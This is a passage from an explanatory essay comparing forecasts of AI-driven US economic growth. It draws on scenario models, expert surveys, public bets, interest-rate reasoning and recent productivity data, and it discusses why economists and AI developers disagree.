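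The extreme scenario is a very large one-off gain that arrives within a few years. In the model, AI's reach and adoption both follow S-shaped curves, which flatten as less cognitive work is left for AI to take over. AI's share of all tasks rises by about 13 percentage points in 2029 and 12 in 2030, and extending the curves gives rises of about 9 points in 2031 and 5 in 2032. Growth would therefore probably slow again unless something else sustained it, such as robots that could do physical work. The projections stop at 2030 largely because the model does not include robots.

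Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the work, lists criticisms from the economists who reviewed it. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data, and more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The last criticism matters most here because faster technological progress could turn a surge in growth into lasting acceleration.

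The Institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model. The typical respondent's answers imply that GDP in 2030 would be 10% higher than without AI, close to the 8.3% in the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

### What the double-digit forecasts claim

Some of the boldest public claims come from people who build AI. Moll and Imas collected three of them:

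- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could see growth of 30% a year and beyond.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas take the last claim to mean growth of 100% a year, but the claim isn't specific about how often the economy would double. Two doublings in a decade require growth of 15% a year, and three require 23%.

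In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested growth of about 5% a year. By October 2026 he was giving a very different figure, saying that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). GDP is almost exactly the same in the Institute's extreme scenario, though the model behind that scenario rules out a singularity.

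The clearest example of hyperbolic growth among recent projections comes from simulations by RAND, an American research organisation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Each simulation ran from 2025 to 2045 with different random values for the uncertain parameters. On average, Agent World grew by 4% to 6% a year, 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World. The median gap was 2.6 points.

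A steady gap of 3.8 percentage points would make Agent World's economy about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. Sytsma's average ratio is higher, between three and nearly four, because in a few simulations growth explodes and Agent World ends up orders of magnitude larger. In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World is growing at least 25 points faster by 2045. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster because Agent World's AI is inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma does not present these results as predictions, and the simulations assume that AI is safe and that the transition costs nothing.

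The next table compares the main forecasts by the kind of growth they imply.

| Forecast | Period | Method | Growth | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 10 years | Four-input formula | 0.07 points a year extra | One-off gain |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 10 years | Same formula | 0.68 points a year extra | One-off gain |
| Moll and Imas (2026) | 10 to 15 years | Judgement | 4% to 5% a year | Not specified |
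| Sytsma (2025), Agent World | 2025 to 2045 | Growth model, random inputs | 4% to 6% a year on average | Mostly moderate, explosive in a few runs |
| Amodei (2026) | Not specified | Judgement | 10% to 15% a year | Not specified |
| Korinek and colleagues (2026), extreme | To 2030 | Task model | 15.4% in the last year | Large one-off gain |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Full automation in 20 years | Growth model | 18% a year | Fast and roughly steady |
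| Aschenbrenner (2024) | About a decade | Judgement | 30% a year and beyond | Possibly accelerating |

The 30% figure in Cunningham's collection comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years.

Moll and Imas think forecasters would make fewer extreme predictions if they first asked how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then worked out the growth rate. This is a useful check because 15% a year sounds modest, but it would make the economy eight times as large in 15 years. However, people's sense of how rich they could become is based on economies in which people did the work, so it may mislead them if AGI arrives.

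### What experts expect if AI becomes very capable

The most detailed survey of expert opinion comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were policy researchers and people at AI companies. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each respondent about eight hours.

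Respondents first gave their overall forecasts, then forecast growth under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do. This scenario is close to AGI with capable robots.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2045–2049, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
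|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are somewhat higher than most official ones, which are close to 2% for the next few years. But no group's median is close to explosive growth, even assuming rapid progress. Economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance on average. The median economist's 80% range for growth in the late 2040s in that scenario was 1% to 7%.

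*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, gives the economists' reasons for their forecasts. They expected companies to take decades to make good use of AI, as happened with electricity and computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy, and several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these problems.

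These reasons are more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. Slow adoption could easily hold growth down for a few years after AI surpassed people at most tasks. By 2050, companies would have had much longer to replace workers with machines that were at least as good and no more expensive. For growth to be only 3.5% then, something more lasting would have to hold it back, such as weak links, regulation or a preference for human service.

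The sample also has weaknesses. About 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous names, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers had tried to recruit. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and location made little difference, but it cannot correct for people who agreed to take part because they already had strong views on AI.

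AI may also have improved faster than respondents expected. In the "moderate" scenario for 2030, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person five days. By November 2026, the time horizons of public models had reached 27 hours. But revising the odds of rapid progress would not change the economists' growth forecasts much, since the median economist expects only 3.5% growth even in the rapid scenario.

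### A bet on 15% growth in a year

A few people have staked money on their forecasts. In August 2026 Moll and a second bettor, Andrew Ho, wagered that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms:

- **Winning condition:** in some quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person must be at least 15% higher than the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore does not count.
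- **Population:** only human beings count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.
- **Stakes:** the fast-growth side put up $60,000 against $240,000, adjusted for inflation. Nobody has deposited the money, so the bet relies on the bettors' reputations.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side makes money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and the other side does if it is below 20%. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll. The stakes may have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports a November description in which Moll risks $80,000 against $20,000 and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side.

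The 20% is a rough guide to what the bettors believe. Someone who expects explosive growth also expects to be richer when it happens, so the winnings would be worth less to them. They could invest the money in AI companies instead. For both reasons, they might take the bet only if they thought the chance was well above 20%.

The bet could be won without hyperbolic growth. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would probably be enough. Its 15.4% is a logarithmic growth rate, equal to an ordinary rise of 16.6%. If population grew by less than 1%, growth per person would still exceed 15%. Hyperbolic growth that reached 15% in 2035 would come too late to win the bet.

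An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders comes closer to testing explosive growth. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. The odds are again four to one, but the stakes are shares in a stock-market fund, so their value moves with the market.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors bet on future growth too, without always meaning to. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used a standard formula for this:

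r = ρ + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ (rho) measures impatience, and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. The last term, θ (theta), measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the data had never passed 5%, which suggests that investors did not expect explosive growth.

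But the 31% applies only if investors are certain. Suppose they think growth over the next ten years will be either 2% or 30%, with various odds. The same assumptions then give these real interest rates on a ten-year loan:

| Chance of 30% growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 31% |

A small chance of explosive growth has little effect on interest rates because lenders care mainly about the case in which growth stays ordinary. If growth exploded, they would be many times richer and repayment would be worth little to them. Interest rates can show that investors don't consider an explosion likely within the life of a loan, but not whether they put the chance at 10% or zero, because government borrowing or heavy investment can easily move rates by a percentage point.

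High interest rates would be ambiguous too because, as Chow and colleagues point out, people who feared AI would kill everyone would also see less reason to save. The method also measures only what investors believe, and they may have thought little about AGI or be wrong about it.

### What the official figures show so far

US productivity grew by 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The article cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% in total between 2022 and late 2024. That is small compared with what AI companies promise, but it is more than a quarter of the growth in those two years, and already more than Acemoglu expected from AI in ten. (The two are not quite comparable, because Acemoglu measured total factor productivity.)

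The improvement may not all be due to AI. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* notes that it began well before most people used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers had led companies to invest in labour-saving equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that a few industries accounted for most of the gains. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, notes that output per hour can rise when workers have more machines or work harder, even if no one has found a better way of doing things.

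GDP growth has been ordinary. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.75% in the first half of 2026, according to Haver Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even though business spending on technology grew by more than 10%. Forecasters in a July survey cited by Zacks expected growth of 2.1% in both 2026 and 2027.

AI has also raised GDP because companies are spending so much to build it. EconoTimes cites a calculation that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it makes anyone more productive. If this spending stopped growing, its contribution to growth would disappear, so the figure is weak evidence of how productive AI will be.

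In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, added an AI adjustment to its productivity forecast for the first time. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, warns that the government could misjudge its future revenue if the productivity gains from AI don't arrive.

The figures show that explosive growth has not begun, but they can't yet show which forecast is right. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the three scenarios differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent before mid-2026, and almost all of the difference appears after 2027. Today's growth of about 2% is therefore consistent with both the modest and the extreme scenario.

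### Why the two sides stay apart

In a discussion of Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, one speaker joked that economists would think a forecast of 10% growth a year by 2035 was insanely high, while people in AI would think it was insanely low.

Cunningham has argued that the two sides disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. The published forecasts support this, since Acemoglu assumes that AI takes on under 5% of tasks, while AI takes on all tasks in the models with 18% and 30% growth. Karger and colleagues tested the idea in a survey by comparing how much respondents' growth forecasts differed within each scenario and between scenarios. They found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive.

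Both findings can be correct. Economists' ten-year forecasts usually start from AI much like today's, so their papers differ in what they assume about capability. When everyone in a survey assumes the same capability, they still disagree about bottlenecks, adoption and demand. Coey likewise traces the gap mainly to economists' belief in weak links. More capable AI will therefore not end the disagreement by itself, because many economists already expect it and still forecast ordinary growth.

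The sides also differ less than they appear to in public debate. In the survey, differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them, and the median AI expert expected overall growth of only 3% in the late 2040s. Economists who forecast low growth don't necessarily dismiss AI. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Acemoglu was among more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed a letter in July calling for research before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

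Each side suspects the other of bias. Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI generalize from their own surroundings. Programmers at AI companies have seen their work change completely in a couple of years, and may assume that hospitals and building firms will change as fast. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth equations as possible sources of bias.

Commercial interests are the most obvious source of motivated reasoning. AI companies need investors to pay for data centres, and a forecast that the economy will double several times in a decade makes the data centres look cheap. Amodei, Douglas and Clark all work for the same company, so their claims are not independent. These commercial interests are a good reason to give little weight to a growth figure that a developer gives without an argument, but a weaker reason to dismiss the economic growth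 models, because anyone can check the models' assumptions and academic economists with no commercial stake built many of them.

An organization's interests do not always predict the conclusions it publishes or funds, either. Anthropic's paper includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters and another in which nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and neither helps the company promote AI. Open Philanthropy, which had earlier published Davidson's case for taking explosive growth seriously, funded the survey in which economists mostly rejected it.

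Economists may err for different reasons. They calibrate their models to a century of steady growth in rich countries, and in the survey several treated the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth as reason in itself to doubt it. Relying on past growth has kept them from making many failed predictions of technological revolution. But it offers little guidance if machines can do all the work, since no economy has ever been in that position. Their estimates of what AI can do also go out of date quickly, as Acemoglu's did.
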